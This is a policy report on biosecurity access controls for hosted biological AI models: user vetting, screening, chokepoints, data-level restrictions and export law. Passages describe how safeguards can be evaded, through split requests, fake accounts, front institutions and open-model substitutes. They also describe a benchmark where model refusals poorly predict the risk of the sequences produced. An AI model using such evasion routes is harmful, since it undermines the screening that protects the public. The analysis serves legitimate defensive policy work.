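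Proponents of API access claim that it can both widen access, by reaching users who could not run a downloaded model, and reduce risk. The provider might ask heavy users for more evidence, or refuse a request involving a dangerous pathogen. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed said that basic checks on API users can keep out automated programs, including general AI models acting on their own.

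The first half of the claim is convincing, but the second half depends on the oversight working. An API also makes the tool easier to use for someone who means harm and could not have run it alone. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many methods for monitoring biological queries are underdeveloped. Until those methods improve, an API clearly reduces risk compared with releasing the same weights to everyone, but it might not compared with releasing nothing.

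The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to apply a similar scheme. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine would combine data and AI tools for everything from tracking a new pathogen to preparing a vaccine for regulators. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* (Carter and Olsen) describes verification that becomes stricter as users ask for riskier capabilities. People who need the full system would also sign legal agreements, and an automated biosecurity agent could watch the system and flag problems. Carter also helped write the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, so CEPI's plan is not independent support for it.

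CEPI has an advantage over a company with thousands of unknown customers because its heaviest users will already have contracts with it or its partners. It would use the same tiers to protect patient records and commercial data, which spreads the cost of checking people. But technical development has only just begun, and CEPI is still working out objective criteria for who qualifies, including how to treat responsible users everywhere fairly.

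### Checking the scientist instead of the design

A provider could avoid asking who its users are if it could reliably recognise dangerous designs. Feldman, Feldman and Anton argue in *Know Your Scientist* (2026) that this is not yet possible. Software can compare a new sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, but it will miss a harmful protein that resembles none of them. Other programs try to infer what a protein does, but they have gaps, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it will be toxic or cause disease. Refusing everything doubtful will therefore block a lot of good research, while refusing only clear matches will miss new threats.

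Providers can decide based on whether they trust the person, as banks do. Banks must verify customers' identities before opening accounts, and they watch for suspicious transactions afterwards without expecting to recognise every criminal payment. Feldman and colleagues propose a similar scheme for biological models, with three tiers.

In the first tier, institutional gatekeeping, researchers apply through their university, company or institute, which confirms who they are, reviews the proposed use and vouches for them. The provider decides which institutions it trusts and requires more of them for riskier models. It also refuses anyone on certain government lists, such as sanctions and terrorism lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

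The second tier is output screening. The provider compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a match that the user's stated purpose does not explain, it can hold the design while a person reviews it. A match alone does not mean refusal, because someone designing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that look like influenza proteins. The same sequences would be odd from someone who said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

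The third tier, behavioural monitoring, tracks a user's activity over time. Repeated flags or unusual access patterns can lead to a review, but only a person can suspend the account.

Feldman and colleagues argue well that content filters are not enough, but user checks depend on those filters more than the comparison with banks suggests. If a new toxin resembles nothing known, the output screen will not flag it, and the behavioural monitor will have nothing to count. The provider would then have only the institution's assurances and whatever it could learn from the pattern of access. Judging a stranger's intentions is also difficult, and a university may be no better at it than software is at assessing a protein.

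The scheme has the advantage that a named person and institution would face consequences if something went wrong. Most legitimate users could probably qualify, because people who can test designs in a laboratory generally belong to an institution or work with one.

American law already divides work this way for dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which agents to regulate and whom to bar, and each registered institution controls access to its own laboratories. Those institutions have a legal duty to do so, whereas Feldman and colleagues want model providers to start checking users voluntarily, through their terms of service. They suggest that research funders such as the National Institutes of Health could later make access checks a condition of grants, and that the government might vet researchers who want to use the riskiest models.

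The two proposals also differ on which models need strict checks. Carter and Butchello would let anyone use a general sequence model through an API if it had no laboratory validation. Feldman and colleagues say that advanced models able to design whole genomes may need much stricter requirements, and cite the Evo 2 paper as an example. The developer of a model like Evo 2 might therefore not have to verify any users under Carter and Butchello's proposal, but might have to accept only institutions with proven oversight under Feldman and colleagues' proposal.

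### One postdoc, two schemes

A postdoctoral researcher working on gene therapy at a small university in Ohio might want to use a hosted model that designs versions of adeno-associated virus. Doctors often use this virus to deliver genes, but some patients are already immune to it, so she wants versions their immune systems will not recognise. Carter and Butchello use this kind of model as their example of a level 3 tool.

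Under one proposed framework, a new postdoc who wanted access to a biological model would apply to the provider herself. If she only wanted to send queries, the provider would check her email address and her link to her university, and perhaps look up the university online. It could do most of this automatically. If she wanted the weights, someone would also need to confirm her identity by video call or from a government ID, and look for her publications. She might have few, but the provider could accept a reasonable explanation instead. The licence would forbid her to pass the model on.

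Under the scheme in *Know Your Scientist*, a researcher would apply through her university, which would confirm her position, consider her project and vouch for her. The provider would then decide whether to trust the university. It might ask whether the university has a biosafety committee, receives federal research money that comes with oversight, or has worked with the provider before. A small university might meet none of these criteria, in which case the researcher's own good record would not be enough. A larger university where she has a collaborator could sponsor her, but it would have to supervise her use of the model and would risk its own standing if she misused it.

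Once she began work, the screening software would probably flag many of her designs because they resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that the designs fitted her declared project and let her continue. She might lose a few hours or a few weeks, depending on how quickly the provider reviewed flags.

Carter and Butchello's framework would be easier for her to get through, particularly if she only wanted to send queries. The other scheme gives the provider better evidence and an institution to hold responsible, but it makes her access depend on her employer's reputation.

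OpenAI's present arrangements are closer to the approach in *Know Your Scientist*. If a postdoc's university has no enterprise agreement, the head of her laboratory must apply for GPT-Rosalind through a plan for American universities. A university email address does not let members of one laboratory use another's approval. The postdoc could apply by herself for the company's general academic offer. According to *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, postdocs need only an eligible affiliation, recent publications in their field and a plan to use the service for research. Anthropic also verifies the head of a laboratory for its discounted science plan and lets that person add the others, but its Fable models still block professional biology queries for them.

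### What the checks can establish

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, from an ID or video call | The applicant is a real, named person, whom the provider can compare with sanctions lists | Who is using the account later |
| Affiliation, from an email address or the institution's word | An institution accepts this person as a member | How carefully the institution chose or supervises them |
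| Purpose, from a project plan or grant | There is a plausible project that needs the tool | Whether the user will do only that project |
| Monitoring of queries and designs | Whether the work appears to match the stated purpose | The danger of an unfamiliar design, or what the user does elsewhere |

None of these checks shows intent. A researcher who means harm may have a real name, a real job and a funded project that needs the model. Feldman and colleagues accept that an insider who works slowly and carefully would be hard to detect, and that a government could set up an institution as a front. They think the scheme would be best at deterring people acting alone. Those people may benefit least from a design tool, since they are less likely to have the skill and equipment to make and test its designs. General AI models could narrow that gap, which makes checks on those models more important.

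Colleagues often share logins, so a provider that has verified one person may be serving several. OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials, and its biology terms list periodic access reviews among the controls a customer might have. If someone breaks the terms using a customer's credentials, the customer must cover any third-party claims against OpenAI that result, unless it is a government body that cannot lawfully agree to this. These terms give customers a reason to be careful, but they do not let the provider identify who is using an account.

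One person or group may also open many accounts. Anthropic reports that people who copy its models' abilities by training other models on their answers often use thousands of fake accounts. These accounts were on its general service, not its vetted programmes, but they suggest that an email check alone will not stop an organised group.

Institutions also vary in how carefully they review projects. One university may have a committee that reviews each project, while another has an administrator who approves them all. A provider could stop accepting endorsements from a careless institution, but this would also punish its honest researchers, and the provider might be reluctant to lose the customers. Feldman and colleagues therefore want providers to share lists of the people and institutions they have excluded, so that nobody on the lists can move to another service. This would make exclusion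 a much stronger penalty, but it would also spread one provider's mistakes to the rest. Feldman and colleagues leave each provider to design its own appeals process.

A user can also split a project into requests that each look harmless. Behavioural monitoring is meant to catch this by reviewing an account's whole history, provided that the earlier requests raised some concern. It works less well when the user spreads the requests across companies. With a shared exclusion list, a provider can see whom others have already caught, but not the queries of someone nobody yet suspects. A user can also run the remaining steps on an open model, where there may be no provider to see them.

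### Little testing so far

Neither proposal is based on a trial. Feldman and colleagues describe a design but report no prototype, and they say providers would have to adjust the flagging thresholds through experience. Carter and Butchello drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 more experts and a workshop in September 2025. Their evidence shows what developers and biosecurity specialists consider practical, but not how many dishonest applicants the checks would stop or how many honest ones they would turn away.

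Providers have published a few relevant figures, but none about vetting. Anthropic says its newer biology safeguards react to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than those it launched with Fable 5. This is a large improvement for students and patients, but it does not help researchers, whose queries still go to the Opus models. The figure also does not measure how many dangerous requests the safeguards catch.

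Trusted-access programmes have been tested less consistently than ordinary services, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. GovAI found that developers' evaluations of biological risk have mostly covered the standard public version of a model. Approved users get a version with looser safeguards, so a test of what the public can get from Fable 5.1 would reveal little about what an approved scientist can get from Mythos 5.1.

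Anthropic assessed the biological risks of Mythos 5.1 using expert testers, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It concluded that the model did not reach the next risk tier in its own policy. The assessment gives some indication of the harm a dishonest approved user could do, but it doesn't test whether the verification programme keeps such people out. The September announcement doesn't include the number of organisations that applied or the number Anthropic refused.

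GovAI recommends that developers evaluate trusted-access deployments specifically, test how well their safeguards resist misuse, and set up ways to monitor and report incidents after release. Its advice is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have special duties under the EU's AI Act. A laboratory that hosts a small protein model would probably not have those duties, but it could use the same tests.

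### Cost, privacy and refused research

Checking users costs money. A small organisation told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time verifying each user of its tools, as well as legal fees for data agreements. Even a simple registration system can fail at a university when the student who maintained it leaves. Carter and Butchello suggest sharing the work. Funders could provide cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, and a common platform could host many tools and verify users for all of them. But the platform would be expensive, and its managers would have to maintain the software for years.

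Feldman and colleagues argue that their scheme costs providers much less than trying to predict whether a protein is dangerous, which may not be possible. They also think researchers would barely notice one more institutional approval. Both points are fair, but the scheme moves much of the cost to universities, and small universities can least afford it. It would cost less if several providers accepted the same approval, but Feldman and colleagues propose sharing only exclusions between providers.

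Privacy worries both individual scientists and companies that do not want a provider to read their unpublished designs. One person told Carter and Butchello that some researchers might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign scientists might also distrust a platform run by the US government. An independent platform, or one run by a research community that already knows its members, would address some of these concerns.

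Anthropic is introducing a system in stages for businesses that use its most advanced models. Customers store their data in cloud accounts they control, and by default they do any human review themselves. A drug company would probably find this much more acceptable than letting Anthropic's staff read its work. But customers would then be reviewing their own employees' suspicious queries, so the arrangement would work best against a rogue employee and poorly against a front company.

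Academic users may get less data protection than enterprise customers. OpenAI does not train its models on enterprise customers' data by default, but its enterprise privacy arrangements do not automatically apply to the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind. Approval to use the models also does not by itself stop OpenAI from retaining data.

Providers admit that their safeguards hinder good research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects and presents vetted access as the remedy. This works for those who qualify, but the programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A provider that can give important customers vetted access may have less reason to improve the safeguards for everyone else, although Anthropic's changes suggest that at least one company is trying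 to do both.

Carter and Butchello recommend that providers publish their criteria and apply them consistently, with enough flexibility for researchers at newer or poorer institutions. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not just an automated system, to make the decision. Human judgement is just as important when screening software stops a design from a user the provider has already admitted. *Know Your Scientist* leaves review times to each provider, so if the software stopped a vaccine researcher's design during an outbreak, the wait would depend on how many qualified reviewers the provider had on duty.

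## Is remote access a real chokepoint for biological design tools?

Checking the users of a hosted model achieves little if people who are refused access can get the same designs elsewhere. Access to hosted biological models would be a chokepoint, meaning a step that misuse must pass through, if it met four conditions: few parties controlled the capable models, substitutes were hard to find, those in control could recognise misuse, and going around them took a lot of money, time or skill. Most biological design tools fail at least two of these conditions. Some new and specialised models come much closer to meeting them, as do the general AI agents that can operate design tools for other people.

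### Who controls the capable tools

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled a risk index of biological AI tools. They searched for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and found 1,131. They then chose 57 of the most advanced and gave each a single score based on how far it could help with misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

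RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) Red, meaning high concern. Several had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were Amber, meaning they need case-by-case assessment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

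The 61.5% is partly a result of the scoring, which counted availability, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. But Chan and colleagues also found no correlation in the index between a tool's capacity for misuse and its accessibility, so developers do not seem to have kept the more dangerous tools to themselves. Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component, which leaves ten with none. Outsiders cannot check individual scores because the index does not name the tools, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. They think the omission was deliberate, since a list of names could help someone looking for a dangerous tool.

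The developers are also widely spread. The full set of tools came from 76 countries, and the 57 advanced ones came from 24. A government could start with a handful of manufacturers to control advanced chips, but there is no similarly short list of developers for biological design tools.

Few of these developers take precautions against misuse. According to a widely quoted figure, only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards. This closely matches a count in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which Villalobos and Atanasov published in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. They collected information on more than 360 biological models, prioritizing recent ones that were notable for capability, scale or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% had safeguards, a term that covered data filtering, risk evaluations, refusing some queries and restricting access.

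A much larger count a year later produced almost the same result. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used language models to search about 34,000 papers for new biological AI models and extract their details. It found 1,196 models released since September 2024, and researchers checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. Only 3.2% of the models had one. More than half of these were leading general-purpose models, included because they can help with biology. Without them, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models.

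Epoch AI's percentages imply that only about one of those 17 models screened queries or outputs during use. The others mostly relied on changing the model after training or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Hosting makes screening during use possible, so hardly any developer of a specialised model has documented using this advantage of hosting.

Both counts rely on what developers have documented, so a university group that vets its users without saying so would appear to have no safeguards. They also weight every model equally, although many are small tools that would be useless to someone planning harm. The low percentages show that documented precautions are rare, but they do not measure the resulting danger.

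Epoch AI also found that about 23% of the 1,196 models had open weights, which is probably an underestimate because it counted a model as open only if its paper said so explicitly. Only 3.8%, or about 45 models, were available solely through an API. Universities produced most of the models, but companies were much more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI judged notable. The number of organizations controlling access might therefore be manageable for the best-known models, though it is far too large for the field as a whole.

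### How quickly open versions follow

A company that keeps a model on its own server controls who uses that model, but others may build one that does the same job. For example, when Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through the company's website. In August, the Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3, an attempt to reproduce AlphaFold 3. In September, Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released the weights of a similar model, Chai-1. Both releases were for non-commercial use.

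Google DeepMind began offering AlphaFold 3's weights to academics in November 2024. That same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under a licence that let anyone use it, including drug companies. They reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. By then, Google had controlled who could access this kind of prediction for three to six months.

Several things made this quick. Google DeepMind had described its method in detail in *Nature*. The main source of training data, the Protein Data Bank, is a public archive, and Epoch AI found that it was the most widely used dataset among biological models. Demand was also high, because drug companies wanted the tool and Google's terms excluded commercial use.

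Other restricted models might stay ahead for longer. A model that predicts how a particular virus will evolve has far fewer potential users than one that predicts protein structures, so fewer groups would try to reproduce it. Google has shared AlphaProteo only with selected partners since 2024, but open tools for designing binders have improved. In Anthropic's own test, nearly half the binders that its model designed with such tools worked. The targets differed from AlphaProteo's, so this does not show that the open tools have caught up, but it suggests that restricting AlphaProteo now prevents less than it did.

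AI may also make copying easier. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that general models may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from published papers, documentation, benchmark data and open software. The brief describes a possibility, but all of those materials were available for AlphaFold 3 in 2024, when people had to do the copying themselves.

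Once an open version exists, other researchers build on it. About one in five of the models Epoch AI counted were fine-tuned from an existing model, and 58 of them were based on the ESM-2 family of protein models. If the original developer later restricted its model, these fine-tuned models would be unaffected.

### When other companies host the same model

Some people who want to use an open model lack the equipment or patience to run it, so companies such as Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap run biological tools for paying customers. NVIDIA also hosts Evo 2, which Arc Institute made. The Apache licence lets anyone host the model without asking the developer, and each host can set its own rules about who may use it, how many queries they may send and what records the host keeps.

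When several companies host the same model, the strictest one cannot set the access rules for the rest. Under the present licence, Arc Institute could not require NVIDIA to make Evo 2's users prove their affiliation. If NVIDIA introduced the check on its own, customers who disliked it could move to a host without one. A developer could write a licence that required hosts to vet their users, but it would have to find the hosts that ignored it and take them to court, perhaps in another country.

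The hosts' customers are often people who cannot easily run the model themselves, and a refusal would matter most to them. If the main commercial hosts agreed on a common minimum check, they could reach many of these users without anyone restricting the weights. The agreement would have to include most of the main hosts, because a single well-known host without checks would make it ineffective.

### What a provider can see

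Hosting a model lets the provider see what people send, but the provider can recognise misuse only if it examines and understands those queries. Chan and colleagues argue that access control is the most important safeguard because others, such as logging and monitoring, depend on it.

Understanding the queries is harder. Requests to a chatbot are in ordinary language and often reveal what the user wants, so the chatbot can refuse them. A protein or DNA model works with sequences and structures, and has no representation of the user's purpose. Chan and colleagues therefore think that refusal training, the main safeguard in chatbots, transfers poorly to biological models, and that most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

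Even when a general model produces the sequence, its refusals may be a poor guide to how risky that sequence is. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, in which language models' refusals poorly predicted the apparent risk of the protein sequences they produced. A provider would need to assess the designs themselves, and the screening software for doing so has the limits that Feldman and colleagues describe.

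Providers could instead rely on verifying their users. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, notes that other fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity.

A provider's ability to recognise misuse also depends on the tool. The provider of a service that designs variants of one gene-therapy virus could define normal use fairly precisely, whereas a general DNA model could receive almost any sequence from almost any kind of biologist.

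### What it costs to go around

Some users can replace a hosted model more easily than others. A state laboratory may have trained computational biologists and a few GPUs. If a provider refuses it access to a hosted structure predictor, its staff can download Boltz-1 and have it working within days. The refusal barely hinders them, and the provider no longer has any record of what they do.

Training a new model is more expensive but within reach of many governments and companies. Epoch AI found that reported training runs ranged from about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a day on one GPU, to 10²⁴, which would cost somewhere in the high millions of dollars. Its researchers think the supply of good data limits progress in biological AI more than computing power does. Someone who could get the right data could usually afford the chips.

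Someone with no training in biology or programming might fail to install an open model, give it the wrong kind of input, or misread its scores. A website that handles these steps is much more useful to them than a download, so being refused access to it is a real obstacle. But these people are also the least able to have a design made and tested, and DNA companies' screening of orders would be a further check at that stage.

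Access control on ordinary design tools therefore does least against the skilled and well-funded actors whom Moulange and colleagues expected to benefit first.

### New models and private data

The case for access control is stronger for new models. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index came out in the 18 months before the research. If the leading tools are replaced that quickly, even a six-month delay covers much of the time a model is among the best. Biosecurity specialists could use those months to test what the model can do and improve DNA order screening before everyone has it.

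Controls also don't seem to be too late. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes a RAND report's lead author as saying that AI is advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The report recommends protecting both biological tools and datasets. If she is right, decisions about the next few generations of models matter more than restricting the current ones.

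Access control should stay effective longest for a model trained on unpublished functional data. Functional data are laboratory measurements of what a gene, protein or virus does, such as how tightly each of a thousand variants binds to a human cell. The groups that copied AlphaFold 3 needed skill and computing power, but they already had the main data. Copying a model trained on private measurements would mean repeating the measurements, which takes a laboratory, staff, specialised instruments and often many months. For pathogens, it may also take permission to handle them.

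Such a model could meet all four conditions. One organisation would control it, and a substitute would require new experiments. Its purpose would be narrow enough for the provider to judge whether a query made sense, and working around it would be slow and expensive. Carter and Butchello's highest risk level describes a similar kind of model, so the controls would work best on the riskiest models. But the organisation would have to keep both the weights and the data private. If it published the data with a journal article, as scientists normally do, someone else could train an equivalent model.

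### Agents as the point of access

General AI agents could move the point of control away from design tools. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expects people to take their biological questions to agents, which will use various narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. The Frontier Model Forum reports that agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating biological tools, which could reduce the expertise users need.

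The studies that Chan and colleagues review suggest that this help is greater for computer tasks than for laboratory work. In a 2026 study covering eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, novices using language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, although those with access made modestly more progress on some steps. Newer models may do better. Still, the evidence so far suggests that agents help novices most with the design stage, where biological design tools are used.

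If less skilled users come to depend on agents, the few companies that run the best agents can decide whether to help them. Most of these companies already have the tools to refuse. Epoch AI found safeguards in 95% of leading general-purpose models. Of the models with safeguards, 95% filtered queries or outputs during use and 62% restricted access in some way.

An agent's provider can also see more than the host of a single tool. It receives the user's request in plain language and a record of which tools the agent called and what each one returned. Someone who asks an agent to improve a brewing enzyme and then steers it towards a toxin leaves a much clearer trail than someone who submits a structure file to a protein designer. The design tools can stay open, since the agent is what makes them usable for novices.

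Controlling access to hosted agents has two weaknesses. Experts do not need an agent, so the control affects only people who do. Users could also run an agent on an open general model, outside any provider's control, though it might be less capable and would need far more hardware than a protein model. Controlling hosted agents is therefore useful only while they are clearly better than those people can run themselves, and that advantage may prove temporary, as AlphaFold 3's lead did.

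### The value of records

A provider can keep a copy of a design even when it cannot tell that the design is dangerous. Unlike a company that only rents out GPUs, the host of a design service could show police which structures a suspect submitted and which sequences came back. If a DNA synthesis company reported a suspicious order, investigators could search the host's records for the same sequence and find out who requested it, when, and what else they tried.

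The provider of a hosted model can record who sent each query, while an open model leaves no such record unless the user keeps one. This is probably the most dependable advantage of hosting, because the provider only has to know who its users are and store what they sent, without predicting what a protein will do.

Chan and colleagues observe that logs are only as useful as the processes for examining them, and a university that hosts a tool on a small grant may never examine them. A careful criminal would also avoid any service that keeps records. The logs would mostly help with people who were careless or had no other way to use the model, and the second group shrinks whenever a good open version appears.

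### Controlling the data as well

Since private data make a model hard to copy, some researchers want to control the most dangerous data before anyone trains on them. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for such controls, based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

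| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The great majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Genome sequences and protein structures of such viruses |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of binding to the tissues of different animals |
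| BDL-3 | How easily viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Sequences labelled with the results of laboratory tests |
| BDL-4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become worse than known natural strains | Tests of variants that evade immunity better |

Data at BDL-0 would carry no restrictions. Restrictions would tighten with each level, and researchers would use the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users run their programs on data that stay in place. Staff or software check the results before they leave the system. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England.

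Bloomfield and colleagues propose keeping the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data inside a controlled environment, where people could query the models only with approved access. A rule about data would therefore produce the kind of hosted model for which access control works best.

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when it was trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. Further training on the missing kind of data restored some of this ability, so leaving data out of an open model is a lasting safeguard only if the data are also hard to get. Bloomfield and colleagues use this to argue that data controls could make it safer to release general models openly, because fewer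 people would have the data needed to adapt them for harm.

Their case depends on the stated assumption that a model needs functional data about viruses to acquire the most worrying capabilities. They expect this because the path from genome to disease is so complicated that it should be hard to predict a virus's behavior from its sequence alone. But they acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences without any functional data. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, the scheme will need revising, because enormous numbers of viral sequences are already public and controls on functional data would achieve much less.

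The scheme also covers only newly created data. It could not recall archives that developers have already copied, and Epoch AI found 38 models trained on data from GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share data quickly. This exception is sensible, and a rule that slowed vaccine research during a pandemic would not last long. But it means data on a new pandemic virus would become public during the outbreak and stay public afterwards.

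The scheme also has practical problems. Trusted research environments have mostly handled statistical work on health records, but large training runs may need special computing clusters or help from the biggest cloud companies, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Somebody would also have to assign each dataset to a level before anyone knew its value to an AI model. A laboratory outside the scheme could make and publish similar measurements.

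For the few models at the top of Carter and Butchello's scale, I expect data controls to add years of delay, while access control alone might add months, because experiments on dangerous viruses are slower and more expensive than training runs.

 

That estimate is a judgement, since nobody has tried the scheme yet. Data controls would do little about general protein design tools, whose training data are public and harmless on their own.

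### Where access control works

Access control affects each class of model differently, and one provider may host models from several classes at once.

| Class of model | Example | Effect of controlling access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, and models fine-tuned from them | Evo 2, Boltz-1, models built on ESM-2 | Does nothing against anyone able to run them | Copies are everywhere, and the developer cannot recall them |
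| Open models that companies host for others | Evo 2 on NVIDIA's servers | Delays less skilled users, if most hosts have similar checks | Customers can move to another host |
| Restricted models with a published method and public training data | AlphaFold 3 at its launch | Delays, by three to six months in that case | Other groups can reproduce the model |
| Restricted models trained on public data, with weights never released | AlphaProteo | Delays, for an unknown time | Open tools for the same task keep improving |
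| Models trained on unpublished functional data about pathogens | Carter and Butchello's highest risk level | Binds while both weights and data stay private | A copy would require new experiments |
| General AI agents that operate design tools | Mythos 5.1 | Binds less skilled users while hosted agents remain clearly better; does little against experts | Experts can run the tools themselves |
| Models that a state weapons programme trains for itself | — | Does nothing | The programme never needs to ask a provider |

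## How far does a government's authority reach over foreign users and foreign hosts?

A government can directly regulate a hosted model when the provider, staff and servers are all in its country. Its authority is weaker when the users are abroad, and weaker still when the host is abroad too. But several American rules apply outside the United States, and some cover services as well as goods. The European Union also claims authority over some foreign companies that serve people in Europe.

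### Four sources of authority

A government's authority is strongest on its own territory. If a biological model runs on a server in Virginia, American law applies to the company operating it, even if the company is Indonesian and all its customers are in Asia. American officials can also enforce the law by seizing the server or freezing the company's American bank account.

Governments can also regulate their own citizens and companies abroad. An American biologist who works for a hosting company in Jakarta still has to obey American rules against helping weapons programmes. A foreign branch is part of the American company that runs it, so American rules usually apply to it too, but a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland is an Irish company. Some American rules cover such subsidiaries anyway. The Iran sanctions apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control, but the Commerce Department's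 2024 proposal for cloud identity checks would have excluded them.

American export controls under the EAR also apply to American chips and unpublished American technology wherever they are. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts is usually exempt, but BIS removed this exemption for the data centres its November 2026 cloud rule restricts. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule still covers American chips once they are built into a foreign-made machine. Authority over an item is useful when the item is hard to replace, as Nvidia's best chips are. It does not help control Evo 2, because the EAR do not cover its published weights.

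Finally, a government can set conditions for doing business in its market. The EU's AI Act works this way, and the United States does something similar with access to its banks. *A Tale Of Two Sanctions Programs*, published by Mondaq (2026), explains that secondary sanctions apply to foreign companies with no American connection. The government cuts these companies off from the American financial system and markets instead of fining them. In August 2026, the Treasury extended this threat to foreigners who operate in Iran's technology sector or give it material support.

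### American rules that already cover services

The EAR control items, so lawyers argue about whether a query is an export. Sanctions explicitly cover services, so this question does not arise. eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) prohibits the unauthorised supply of goods, technology or services to Iran from the United States, or by Americans anywhere. eCFR's *Provision of services* adds that the ban applies when someone in Iran receives the benefit. If a researcher in Tehran queries a protein model in Virginia, the provider performs the service in the United States and the researcher receives the benefit in Iran. The ban applies even if the weights stay in Virginia and the answer contains no controlled technology.

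The sanctions exempt "information or informational materials", which Legion LegalTech claimed covers Fable 5 and its answers. But the Iran regulations exclude material that was "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, as well as help in creating or altering material. A published paper clearly qualifies for the exemption. A protein sequence that a model writes on request probably does not, because it did not exist before the request. Legion could reply that this exclusion is the Treasury's interpretation of the statute, and that a court might read the exemption more broadly.

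A second rule concerns biological weapons directly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control Americans' activities connected with such weapons, as well as exports, according to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). Under the resulting section of the EAR, 744.6, US persons need a licence to "support" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*). Support includes any "contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" that work. The section allows no licence exceptions, and BIS will refuse a licence if the help would make a material contribution to the weapon.

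Section 744.6 therefore confirms the broad reading that Bloomfield and colleagues gave, and it applies even if no item subject to the EAR is transferred. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence because an activity could involve this kind of support. BIS would not need to show that a query releases the model, but it would still have to connect the activity to a weapons programme. It might be able to do that for a named institute or a type of output, but hardly for every foreigner.

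"US person" here means American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. A Singapore subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, but its American employees are.

The Iran ban blocks even harmless work, such as a student designing a brewing enzyme, because of where the user lives. Section 744.6 covers dangerous help to a customer in any country, but only if the provider knows enough about what the customer is doing.

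### The European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation sets common export rules, and national authorities issue the licences. Its definition of an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, or making them available in electronic form to people there. "Making available" could mean letting someone download a copy or letting them use a program that stays on a European server.

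Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, studied cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet. Customers usually run the laboratory's software through a web page without receiving a copy. The researchers found that governments interpret "export" differently, so the same hosted software might need a licence in one country and not in another. They also note that some countries might control software that uses proprietary machine learning to predict protein structures or design molecules. Two European companies hosting identical models could therefore face different rules.

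The regulation also covers technical assistance, which it defines to include support with development or testing and "any other technical service". Assistance involving listed items needs authorisation if the national authority has told the provider that the items may be for a biological weapons programme. A provider that discovers this itself must notify the authority.

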